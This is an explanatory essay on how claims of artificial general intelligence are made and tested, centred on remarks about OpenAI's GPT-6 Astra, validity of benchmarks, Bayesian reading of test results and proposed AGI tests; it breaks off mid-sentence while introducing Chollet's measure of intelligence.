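# Claims of artificial general intelligence: how AI projects certify, deny or forbid them

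## What a claim of general intelligence consists of

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for an AI system with general, roughly human-level ability, though people disagree about exactly what that means. An AGI claim is a statement that a particular system is or is not an AGI. Companies, research groups and individual programmers make such claims, in places as different as a corporate charter and the front page of a hobby project.

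The best-known recent case followed OpenAI's release of its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At the launch briefing a reporter asked whether Astra marked the arrival of AGI, and OpenAI's president and co-founder, Greg Brockman, answered, "For me personally, I do think we're there", according to Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Within the week Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips OpenAI used to train Astra, declared that "AGI has arrived", as Revell (2026) reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. Neither man defined AGI or named a test that Astra had passed.

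### Did OpenAI make the claim?

Press reports that week differed on whether OpenAI had claimed AGI. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) attributes the greeting to the company in its headline, but the story reports that Brockman closed the briefing with those words, said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, and left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, summarized Brockman's position as a belief that Astra "qualifies as AGI". Android Authority reported that OpenAI "isn't officially calling" the model AGI, and Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* found no formal claim in the launch materials. Gizmodo described OpenAI as "claiming" the AGI era in the web address of its story, but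 as "not quite declaring AGI" in the text.

OpenAI's release page, *GPT-6 Astra*, contains no claim of AGI. On it the company calls Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" ("aligned" meaning, roughly, that it does what its users and makers intend) and lists several dozen test results. The letters "AGI" appear only in the name ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests.

The omission was probably deliberate, though the evidence is indirect. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, the interviewer calls the announcement "very matter of fact" next to those of OpenAI's competitors. Asked whether to describe AI as a tool or as something grander, Brockman replies that the team spends a lot of time thinking about what it wants to talk about and how to present it.

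The interview also shows how loosely Brockman holds the claim. He says that "in some ways" we are "into the AGI era now", but he doesn't settle on which system gets us there: "maybe it was the previous model, maybe it's Astra, maybe it's the next model". He thinks that somewhere in that range "we're going to cross most people's AGI threshold". He went further at the briefing. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies* gives the fuller version, in which he said that people looking back in a couple of years will date the creation of AGI to about this time, and added, "I think it might be about this model". Brockman therefore made at least three separate statements. One describes an era without naming a system, and another predicts, with a "might", what people will say later. Only "we're there" is a verdict on the present, and he marked it as his own. Constantin's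 "qualifies" is a fair reading of that last remark, given the question Brockman was answering, but it omits the hedges around it.

OpenAI's president said at a press briefing the company organised that he thinks Astra is an AGI, but OpenAI itself did not claim this. Several people normally review a company document, and it stays available, so outsiders can compare the company's later conduct with it. An officer's opinion commits only the officer, who may later change their mind. Officers also disagree with one another. Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release* reports that days before the launch, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called AGI "at best" a "very poorly defined term" on a podcast. If every remark by an executive counted as the organisation's position, OpenAI would have held both that it had reached AGI and that the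 term is very poorly defined.

A less charitable reading, which has some force, is that Brockman was treating AGI as a marketing term. Siegler (2026) reaches this conclusion in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* and adds that using the term this way does OpenAI no harm. When reporters asked Brockman whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he didn't say yes or no. He said that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". The company did get headlines, which may well explain why it was content to leave the matter vague, but that doesn't make its president's opinion a company finding.

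### From a conference paper to a company charter

Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997 in a paper on nanotechnology, arms races and international security, but hardly anyone adopted it. He meant machines that would rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, and that could acquire general knowledge, reason with it, and replace human intelligence in practically any industrial or military operation.

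The term resurfaced around 2002, when the AI researcher Ben Goertzel was looking for a title for a book of essays and Shane Legg, who had worked for him, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin published the book under that name in 2007, and an annual AGI conference began in 2008. The people involved wanted a word for what the founders of AI had pursued in the 1950s, as opposed to "narrow" programs that played chess or recognised speech. They used AGI mostly as the name of a research aim, so they could work on it without specifying when a machine would count as an AGI.

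Legg co-founded DeepMind in 2010 with the aim of building general intelligence, and OpenAI followed in 2015. In 2018 OpenAI published a Charter in which it promised to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity and defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard divides this definition into two requirements. The system must be capable across many kinds of work (breadth), and it must do the work without a person directing each step (autonomy).

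The Charter's definition is stricter than Gubrud's description in requiring the system to outperform people rather than just rival them, but looser in requiring this only for most of the work that somebody would pay for. OpenAI did not specify in the definition whether "most" refers to tasks, jobs or wages, or whether the humans are average workers or good ones. The company has also not kept to a single wording. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, a February 2023 post, Altman described AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", without mentioning work.

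Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI's founders had expected a point that everyone would recognise as AGI, and that "it hasn't played out like that at all". He now calls AGI "this blurry thing".

### The six parts of a claim

A complete AGI claim has six parts: a system, a definition of AGI, a test of whether the system meets that definition, the evidence from the test, a certifier, and a consequence. The certifier is the person or body whose verdict counts for the purpose at hand, and the consequence is what changes if the verdict is yes.

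The table below fills these in for Brockman and Huang. For comparison, the last column has another statement about Astra, which OpenAI did put on its release page. In it, OpenAI says the model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities.

| Part | Brockman: "we're there" | Huang: "AGI has arrived" | OpenAI: Astra is "Critical" in cybersecurity |
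|---|---|---|---|
| System | Astra, perhaps, or the current run of models | Astra, by context | Astra, with tests run without its production safeguards |
| Definition | Blank | Blank | The Critical level in the Preparedness Framework |
| Test | Blank | Blank | Internal and third-party expert evaluations |
| Evidence | Solved mathematics problems, usefulness in work and life | Blank | Scores on exploit-building tests, working attacks on hardened browsers |
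| Certifier | Himself, then the users | Himself | OpenAI |
| Consequence | None | None | Restricted access, extra safeguards and monitoring |

Someone who says "Astra is an AGI" should be able to say which configuration of Astra they mean. A model always runs inside a harness, the software that gives it prompts, tools and memory, and the harness can greatly affect its performance. On the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3, Astra scored 99.9% in one harness and 62.7% in another. Safeguards also matter. OpenAI ran the main exploit-building tests on Astra without production safeguards, while the customer version refuses to write even a proof-of-concept exploit.

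Brockman did not use the Charter's definition, though it was available to him. He came closest to giving his own in the Stratechery interview. He praised Alan Turing for seeing in 1950 that "intelligent" was not well defined and for replacing it with a workable test, whether a person can tell the machine from a human in conversation. Later he suggested that the real question is whether a system behaves as one would expect "a real AI" to behave, learning from its user and adapting to the user's needs. That could be the start of a definition, but it doesn't specify how much a system must learn or how quickly, so no system could fail it. Brockman also cited no opinion poll, which would be the appropriate test if what counts is "most people's AGI threshold".

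As evidence, Brockman pointed to old mathematical problems that models like Astra have solved and to their everyday usefulness, and the release page reports many test scores. By OpenAI's own figures, Astra gets 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad set of expert questions. Without a definition of AGI, it is impossible to tell which of these scores bears on it. In the same tables, Claude Fable 5.1, from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, beats Astra on Humanity's Last Exam (65.0%) and on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (65.7 against 61.2), which combines several tests. Anyone who calls Astra an AGI because of its broad test scores should therefore call Fable 5.1 one too, but neither Brockman nor Huang did.

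TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* points out that the launch materials did not include a score on GDPval, OpenAI's own test of economically valuable tasks. That makes GDPval the closest thing the company has to a test of its Charter's definition of AGI. The omission is weak evidence, and even Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*, a hostile commentary, concedes that it does not disprove AGI and that a high score would not have proved it.

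Brockman and Huang both had a stake in the matter they judged, Brockman as president of the company selling the model and Huang as a supplier to that company. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* points out that this was Huang's second such announcement of the year; for the earlier one he had cited the popularity of AI agents. An interested judge can be right, but without a test, outsiders have only the judge's word to go on, so the stake matters more. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI tests, was the obvious outside candidate, but it declined to certify Astra as AGI. It let OpenAI quote its praise of Astra on the release page, but only for "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". Business Standard reports that the foundation also said the result is not proof of AGI, since the test's environments are closed and rule-bound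 in a way that the world is not.

The last part of a claim is its consequence. A claim by OpenAI used to have a large one under its contract with Microsoft, until the two companies amended the contract in April 2026. No public authority has put anything in its place. Constantin notes that the American pre-release review Brockman cited is voluntary and that Europe has no pre-release check. OpenAI's Charter still commits it to stop competing with another safety-minded project that comes close to AGI first and start helping it, but that clause doesn't apply to an AGI of OpenAI's own. Brockman could therefore say what he thought without consequence, which is perhaps a reason to take his claim as sincere, but also a reason not to rely on it.

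The cybersecurity column shows that OpenAI can fill in every part of a claim when it has to. Axios describes the Critical level as the potential to find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI tested for that, published results, and limited the most dangerous abilities to a small group of testers. The claim could still be wrong, and nobody independent has judged it, since OpenAI is both developer and judge, but readers can argue with its parts. Astra may meet the Charter's definition, but Brockman's "we're there" gives readers no way to check, so they can only agree or disagree.

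### What the claim is not

Three other ideas tend to get mixed up with AGI, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

Superintelligence means an AI system that greatly exceeds human ability in almost all areas. Exceeding it in one area is far more common. For example, OpenAI reports that Astra helped mathematicians show that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 186 apart, improving on the previous best bound of 240. Yet Astra completed only 41.4% of AutomationBench, a test of multi-step office workflows. It is therefore not a superintelligence, and the prime number result alone doesn't make it an AGI.

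A system is conscious if it feels, that is, if there is something it is like to be that system. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, said publicly that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. He was not claiming that LaMDA could do most people's jobs, and it plainly could not. A system with no inner life could also satisfy the Charter's definition, which concerns only the work that gets done. Brockman himself separates consciousness from general intelligence. In the Stratechery interview he says that people are valuable because they have feelings and not just because they can do tasks, and a little later he says that we have entered the AGI era.

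The EU's AI Act of 2024 defines a "general-purpose AI model" as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can go into many different products. Despite the similar name, the term does not mean AGI, and its threshold is low. Under guidelines that the European Commission issued in 2025, a model that generates language usually qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, took about three times that. A developer that states its product is a general-purpose AI model therefore accepts legal duties, such as keeping technical documentation and publishing a summary of its training data, but makes no claim about human-level ability.

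### Where projects write it down

Brockman spoke at a briefing and in an interview, which are poor sources for a project's considered position. Documents the project issues under its own name are better sources. The form an AGI claim takes in these documents depends partly on each document's purpose.

A charter sets out what an organisation is for. It is a natural place to define AGI and make promises about it, but it seldom contains a verdict on an actual system because organisations write it years ahead. A contract divides money and rights between parties. If a contract mentions AGI, the lawyers on both sides will want to know who decides whether it has been achieved, so certifiers and consequences get the most attention in contracts, usually out of public view. Company filings inform investors, and executives tend to be more careful in them than on a stage because misleading investors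 can bring liability.

Other documents describe the AI system more directly. In a technical report, researchers explain how they built a system and how it scored, for readers who may want to check or repeat the work. A system card is a developer's published account of a model's abilities, tests and risks, usually released with the model. It goes with a safety policy, such as the Preparedness Framework, in which the developer sets in advance the levels of ability that call for extra precautions. A release page is for customers and the press, and superlatives are normal there, so the missing word on Astra's page is more significant than it would have been in a system card.

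Most small projects have only a README, the text file in a software repository that explains what the program does and how to run it. A lone developer may have to use it as charter, technical report and advertisement. Some developers include a non-claim, an explicit statement of what the project does not claim, such as "this is not an AGI". A few adopt a claims policy, a written rule on what the project may say about itself and what evidence it needs to say it.

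The parts of a single claim rarely appear in one document. OpenAI's definition is in a 2018 charter, its evidence is on a 2026 release page, and the consequence was in a contract that no longer includes it. Anyone who wants to check whether Astra is an AGI in OpenAI's sense has to gather these parts and then find a test that connects the definition to the scores.

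## What a test result can show about generality

Suppose OpenAI did name a test of AGI, and Astra passed it. To conclude that Astra is generally intelligent, we would still need the premise that only a generally intelligent system would pass. People who announce test results seldom state this premise, and for most tests nobody has shown it to be true.

In 2024 Google DeepMind described AlphaGeometry, a program that solves hard geometry problems, as a milestone towards AGI. Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024) reply in *Position: Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims* that researchers began this kind of work in the 1950s. The theorems of Euclidean geometry all follow from a fixed set of axioms, so a program can prove them by logical inference alone, without a language model. A program can therefore do geometry without being able to do anything else.

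Concluding that a system lacks general intelligence because it failed T requires a different premise, that every generally intelligent system would pass T. This premise is often easier to defend, because a test's designer can choose a task that almost any person can do. A test can satisfy one premise without the other, and few satisfy both.

### Five kinds of validity

Psychologists have worked on a similar problem for over a century, because nobody can observe intelligence directly in people either. They use the term "construct validity" for how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure. According to *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents, people who evaluate AI have paid the idea little attention.

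*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) adapts the psychologists' tools to AI. It first distinguishes claims about things that can be measured directly, such as a model's accuracy on the linear algebra questions in a particular textbook, from claims about constructs, which are abstract qualities like "mathematical reasoning" that researchers can measure only indirectly. AGI is a construct under most definitions.

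Salaudeen and colleagues' main example is a system that accurately solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. They find it reasonable to conclude that the system can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, because olympiad problems often call for techniques of that kind. The conclusion that it has reached the mathematical reasoning of a human expert is much weaker, because human reasoning also takes common sense, adaptability and some awareness of one's own thinking, and olympiad results provide little evidence of those. The wider the gap between what someone measured and what they claim, the more evidence they need. A test is therefore valid or invalid only in relation to a particular claim.

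The framework has five kinds of validity. In the table below, the third column gives the olympiad example and the last column gives the corresponding question about an AGI claim.

| Kind of validity | General question | Olympiad results as evidence of reasoning | Test scores as evidence of AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Does the test cover all relevant cases? | Do olympiad problems cover enough of what reasoning involves? | Do the tasks cover enough of what a general system should be able to do? |
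| Criterion | Do scores agree with an accepted standard, or predict one? | Does olympiad accuracy predict results on tests of common sense? | Do scores predict anything that people already accept as a sign of generality? |
| Construct | Does the test measure the intended quality? | Does it capture all the parts of reasoning, and only those? | Could a system score well from memory or by a shortcut? |
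| External | Do results hold in other settings? | Does the skill carry over to textbook questions in other formats? | Does the skill carry over from closed puzzles to open-ended work? |
| Consequential | What happens when people act on the results? | Does the pursuit of olympiad scores narrow research? | What would companies and governments do if they believed the claim? |

AGI claims have particular trouble with criterion validity. A doctor can check a new blood test against a biopsy, but there is no accepted test of AGI to check a new one against. People are the only systems everyone agrees are generally intelligent, and a test that works on people may not work on machines. Someone who passes the bar exam can almost certainly take a phone call, notice that a client is upset and find the courtroom. The examiners don't test for these abilities because they can assume them in a person, but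 they can't assume them in a language model. David Rein, a researcher at the evaluation group METR, made a related point in an early 2025 Science News article, *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*. He said that a model that passes the bar exam or the medical boards may well not perform like an expert in messy, real conditions.

In *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) assess three claims that someone might base on a high GPQA score. GPQA is a set of 448 graduate-level science questions, of which experts with doctorates answer only 65% correctly. They find that a high score mostly supports the first claim, that a model can answer multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry at that level. To support the second, that it can do the same in specialised science generally, a developer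 would need to add fields such as medicine and engineering, and questions without answer options. They judge the third, that the model has general reasoning ability, to be largely unsupported. To support it, someone would have to show, among other things, that GPQA scores correlate with results on other reasoning tests and that the performance carries over to logic puzzles or philosophy. Salaudeen and colleagues call their scoring subjective, and a reader could judge the claim about specialised science to be better supported than they do. But AGI is a broader claim than general reasoning, which they already find the least supported of the three.

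Several commentators on Astra worried mainly about external validity. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of AI companies, called Astra's success on the ARC-AGI puzzles impressive but not proof of AGI. In remarks that a user posted in the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, he expected it to have many problems with open-ended tasks and to perform best in domains where a computer can verify the answer. Most benchmarks come from such domains because benchmark designers need to score the answers.

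### When a failure counts for more than a pass

A discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, contains a blunt rule about one of these puzzle tests: solving it doesn't mean that a system is an AGI, but failing to solve it means that the system isn't. Simple arithmetic provides a sound argument for a milder version of this rule, though the rule as stated may look like a sceptic's trick because no result could count in favour of AGI.

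In a hypothetical group of 100 AI systems, 20 are general and 80 are not, so the odds that any one of them is general are 1 to 4. The general systems in this example pass the test 95% of the time. The others pass 60% of the time, because they can use memorised answers or some narrow skill.

| | General | Not general | Total | Share that is general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 19 | 48 | 67 | about 28% |
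| Fail | 1 | 32 | 33 | about 3% |

Before the test, the probability that a given system was general was 20%. A pass raises it to about 28%, and a failure cuts it to about 3%. The general rule is Bayes' theorem, which in terms of odds is:

odds after the result = odds before × (chance of the result if general ÷ chance of the result if not)

The fraction is 0.95 ÷ 0.60, or about 1.6, for a pass and 0.05 ÷ 0.40, or one eighth, for a failure. A pass is weak evidence of generality because many other systems also pass. General systems hardly ever fail, so a failure is strong evidence against it.

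A post on the same forum, *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, claims that no result on such a test, not even 100%, would show that a system is an AGI. That is right if "show" means "prove", but a pass does raise the probability a little, and several passes could raise it a lot. A system that passed five such tests would have a 71% chance of being general if the tests were independent, meaning that passing one would not make a non-general system more likely to pass the next. That is a big assumption for language models, because a model may pass all five after seeing similar questions in training. In that case, the five passes would be little more evidence of generality than one.

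Pass rates also change over time, as developers train their systems with a popular test in mind. If 90% of the non-general systems passed, a pass would raise the probability only from 20% to 21%. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, connect this kind of training with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. They also cite an experiment in which researchers hid one of the wrong options in multiple-choice questions. Some commercial models could guess the hidden option, which is hard to explain unless they had been trained on the questions. Landgrebe and Smith hold that AGI is mathematically impossible, so for them the probability before any test is zero and no result could change their minds, but their evidence about flawed tests doesn't depend on that view.

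The rule about failure holds only for tests that nearly every general system would pass. GPQA is no such test, because most people would do badly on it and most people are generally intelligent. Hangman is a better candidate. In the forum discussion about o3, one user reports that they asked OpenAI's o4-mini, a model from 2025, to think of a word for them to guess. The model told them that there was no B in it, and later revealed that the word was "butterfly". A mistake like that is more informative about generality than a wrong answer on quantum chemistry. (Another user had just tried hangman and found that the model played fine, but in that game the human had chosen the word.)

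A failure is also weaker evidence if it comes from the way the evaluators set up the test. In the same example of 200 systems, 40 of them general, a technical fault might make half of each group fail whatever their ability. Then 19 general systems and 48 others would pass, so a pass would still mean a 28% chance of being general. But 21 general systems and 112 others would fail, so a failure would cut the probability only from 20% to 16%. A pass would now be the stronger evidence, because the fault causes failures but no passes. If the evaluators found that the fault alone caused a particular failure, the probability would go back to 20%.

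Such faults are common. Landgrebe and Smith report that in February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 problems that a strong model had repeatedly failed to solve in SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming benchmark. OpenAI found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including automatic checks that rejected working solutions. It also found that models from several developers could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory. Scores on this benchmark therefore reflect flawed problems and memorized solutions as well as programming ability.

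Astra's two scores on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3 raise the same problem. Astra scored 62.7% in a harness where it keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward, and 99.9% in one that also preserves its reasoning from one request to the next, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Anyone who takes the lower score as a sign that Astra lacks some general ability has to explain why that ability appears when the model can remember its reasoning. People solve these puzzles with their memories intact, so I don't think the lower score is strong evidence of a failure, though one could reply that a general system ought to manage with notes.

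### Trying the evidence on simple models

The 60% in the example was made up. Researchers can estimate the real figure for a test by running it on systems that nobody considers general. Altmeyer and colleagues did this for a kind of evidence that comes from inside a model.

In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark fed the names of places to Meta's language model Llama-2 and recorded the numbers this produced inside the network. They then used a simple regression, known as a linear probe, to predict each place's latitude and longitude from those numbers. The predictions were good, and the finding spread on X as a sign that language models learn literal maps of the world. Gurnee and Tegmark made more careful claims in the revised version of their paper.

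Altmeyer and colleagues looked for similar patterns in four much simpler models:

- **An untrained neural network.** They gave a small network with random weights data on 4,217 places, including a noisy version of each place's coordinates, and mixed in 490 columns of random numbers. They did no training at all. A probe fitted to most of the places still predicted the coordinates of the rest well enough to draw a rough map.
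- **Principal component analysis.** This is an old statistical method for compressing many columns of data into a few. They applied it to the interest rates on US government bonds, and the first two components closely followed the average level of the rates and the gap between long-term and short-term rates, both of which economists use to judge the economy.
- **A small autoencoder.** This network squeezed the bond data through a layer of six neurons to predict economic growth. A probe on that layer recovered the level and the gap reasonably well, though only on the data used to fit it.
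- **FOMC-RoBERTa.** Other researchers had trained this language model to label statements by the US central bank as "hawkish" (in favour of high interest rates), "dovish" or neutral. Probes on it could predict inflation about as well as a simple forecasting model.

To test whether FOMC-RoBERTa had learned some economics, the researchers gave it sentences about birds, such as "The number of hawks is at all-time highs." If the model understood inflation, the number of hawks should make no difference. But the probe predicted higher inflation for sentences about growing numbers of hawks and lower inflation for sentences about falling numbers of doves. The effect was only somewhat weaker than for sentences about prices.

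The experiments have weaknesses. The untrained network received noisy coordinates as part of its input, whereas Llama-2 received only names and must have learned the locations in training. The bird test used only ten sentences per category. The researchers wrote five of these and picked the other five by hand from a ChatGPT-generated list, which they had first sorted by the probe's predictions. This selection may have exaggerated the effect.

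The main point made by Altmeyer and colleagues still holds. If a map or an interest rate can be read from the internals of a model that no one considers generally intelligent, then finding one inside a large language model is not evidence of AGI. The experiments don't show that large models lack understanding, and they have no bearing on tests of what a model can do, such as whether it can solve an unfamiliar puzzle. The paper's advice does apply to those tests. Altmeyer and colleagues want researchers to consider how likely a result is if their hypothesis is false, as well as if it is true, to treat "this is not AGI" as the default, and to run tests that a non-general system would probably fail.

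### The tests that researchers have proposed

On 10 September 2026, a week after Astra's release, the AGI Society, the scholarly body that organizes the annual AGI conference, published a comparison of the model's results with the tests of general intelligence that researchers have proposed. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) responds to Brockman and Huang, and points out that no empirical test of AGI is generally accepted.

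Proposed tests of machine intelligence include Turing's conversation test of 1950, which he called the imitation game. To pass the Lovelace Test, a machine must produce something that its designers can't explain from the way they built it. Nils Nilsson's employment test requires machines to do the jobs that people are paid to do. In the coffee test, a machine has to enter a stranger's home and make a cup of coffee. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* says people often attribute this test to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. The robot student test requires a robot to enrol at a university and earn a degree. José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe proposed a more abstract test that automatically generates new interactive environments and adjusts to systems of any speed or level of ability.

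The society accepts Astra's own results on several newer benchmarks as evidence on several proposed components of general intelligence. It cites the two ARC-AGI-3 scores and OpenAI's figures for mathematics, computer use and office work. For the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, its table has only "Prior GPT evidence", meaning results from Astra's predecessors. A newer model is usually more capable, but this evidence is still weaker than it may seem, because developers also train models to say that they are AI systems. A model that says so will lose the imitation game however capable it is.

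The society notes that nobody has directly evaluated Astra on some of the other proposed dimensions. The evaluations it lists cover reasoning, browsing, software, cybersecurity, science and professional work, all of which a model can do through a computer. None tests whether Astra could find the coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. Astra's scores of 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic office tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench give some indirect evidence of how it would do on Nilsson's test. But these benchmarks only sample separate tasks, and a job involves more than that.

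Whether the missing tests matter depends on the definition of general intelligence. The coffee test is essential if the definition includes handling objects, but if it covers only mental work, failing the test would show only that Astra has no body. One expert interviewed for Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here experts disagree* doubted that there will ever be a single test, because of the word "general" in the name. Another said that she did not believe Astra was an AGI on the public evidence, because no definition is stable enough to judge it by. The lack of a stable definition is equally a reason not to say confidently that Astra isn't an AGI.

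*How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* proposes a "Turing-AGI Test" in place of a fixed list of tasks. A judge designs the tasks and doesn't reveal them in advance, so developers can't train a model for them. This helps with content validity, since the judge can probe wherever the system looks weak. But two judges may set very different tasks, which makes it hard to compare systems or repeat a result.

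The society also addresses what counts as one system. Within days of Brockman's and Huang's remarks, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations that describe how fluids move. According to OpenAI, an internal model more capable than Astra produced the proof, and Astra then helped put it into a form a computer can check. Independent mathematicians still had to examine it. If the proof is correct, it is evidence of what OpenAI can build, but not that Astra could have found it.

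Generality means having many abilities in one system. A folder containing a chess program, a translation program and a tax program covers three very different tasks, but it is not a more general intelligence than the programs in it. If OpenAI connected several models so that they worked as one, the combination might be a general system, but the claim would then be about the combination, and someone would have to test that. The society's use of evidence from earlier GPT models carries a milder risk of crediting one system with another's abilities, so the society has good reason to mark that evidence separately, as it does.

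### Criteria fixed in advance

A developer who picks a test after seeing the scores can choose one its model passes, and a sceptic can add a new requirement each time a model meets the old ones. Both can avoid suspicion by writing down their criteria beforehand.

Marcus did this in December 2024, in a bet with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. They agreed on ten tasks:

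1. Watch a new film, follow its plot and characters, and know when to laugh.
2. Read a new novel and answer questions about it that go beyond the literal text.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without making things up.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
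7. Write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, with little or no human help.
8. Write screenplays worthy of an Oscar, again with little or no help.
9. Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, also with little or no help.
10. Translate arbitrary mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that a computer can verify.

According to the AGI Society, Marcus and Brundage regard success at eight or more tasks as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI, and Marcus cited the list in his reply to Huang. The bet is still open. Some of Astra's results bear on individual tasks. Its work on the Navier–Stokes proof is relevant to the tenth, though that is a single proof and the task covers arbitrary ones. Its ARC-AGI-3 result is relevant to the fourth, though the test's environments are simpler than most video games. On legal work, Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes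 a research head at the legal AI company Harvey, who compared Astra's approach to that of a discerning lawyer. But the quotation comes from OpenAI's own announcement, and a customer's praise does not show that the citations would hold up when a judge checked them.

Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. The Pulitzer, Oscar and Nobel tasks are the obvious candidates, and a system that managed all seven of the others would still need one of these three to reach the threshold of eight. Hardly any human could pass, so failure on the Marcus–Brundage list is weak evidence against generality, whereas success would be strong evidence for it. In the earlier example of 100 systems, if 5 of the 20 general systems passed and only 1 of the other 80 did, a pass would raise the probability of generality from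 20% to 83%, while a failure would lower it only to 16%.

Forrester also accuses Marcus of shifting the debate, because Marcus had helped write a separate definition of AGI and then turned to the tasks from his bet. That is a fair complaint about consistency, but the tasks had been public for more than a year and a half before Astra's release, so Marcus didn't invent them in response to it.

The forecasting site Metaculus needed fixed criteria for a different reason. Its users predict when the first "weakly general AI" will appear, and the site can only score them if it is clear what would settle the question. Its rules require a single system to do four things:

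- reliably pass a text-based Turing test of the kind that would have won the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a former contest for chatbots;
- score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, sentences in which a reader needs common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admission test, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
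- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen alone, and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

The rules also exclude a bundle of specialised programs. The system must be unified enough, for example, to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or report on its progress in the game. This requirement addresses the AGI Society's concern about adding up the achievements of several systems.

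The question was still open in July 2026, but this is weaker evidence about the abilities of current models than it may seem. Developers train large language models on text from across the web, which probably includes more than ten SAT exams, and Landgrebe and Smith point out that outsiders can rarely rule out such contamination. A model could therefore be excellent at the mathematics and still break the limit on SAT exams in its training data. The limit has a good purpose, which is to stop systems from passing by memory, but it also excludes systems that could pass without relying on memory. The Loebner contest no longer takes place, so someone would have to organise a comparable test, and developers have little commercial reason to spend time on an Atari game from 1984.

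One can also object from the other side that four tasks are too few. A system could meet all of them and be unable to plan a week's work or learn a new job, and the word "weakly" in the question's name reflects this. The forum post about 2030 argues that a bad measure of a complex idea is worse than none, and compares it to defining happiness as the number of times a person smiles in a day. That goes too far for a forecasting question, because forecasters need something they can settle. The objection is stronger against treating the day the question resolves as the day AGI arrived.

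## Learning new tasks efficiently as the criterion

Metaculus limits the SAT exams allowed in the training data to try to exclude systems that pass a test because they have practised for it. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, built a theory of intelligence on the same concern. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce that skill with enough training data. He wants to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

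### How developers buy skill

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching through possible moves. People plan, remember and learn when they play chess, and in the 1970s many researchers had thought a machine would need the whole range of human reasoning to play it well. Neither Deep Blue nor the knowledge of how to build it was much use outside similar board games. Chollet credits the intelligence to Deep Blue's programmers, because they had worked out how to play and written it into the program.

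Training data, like hand-written code, can make a program skilled at a task without making it good at generalising. Chollet imagines a lookup table that matches each new situation to the most similar one in its memory and repeats the response stored there. Given unlimited examples, the table could master any video game while hardly generalising. His real example is OpenAI Five, a program that learned the game Dota 2 from 45,000 years' worth of play and beat top human players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days. It could also play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of its more than 100 characters.

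### The measure

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a scope of tasks, given its priors, its experience and the difficulty of generalising. To make this exact he uses algorithmic information theory, where H(x) is the length of the shortest program that produces x, and H(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that produces x when it has y to start from. If S is the shortest program that performs a given task at a chosen level of skill, the four terms are:

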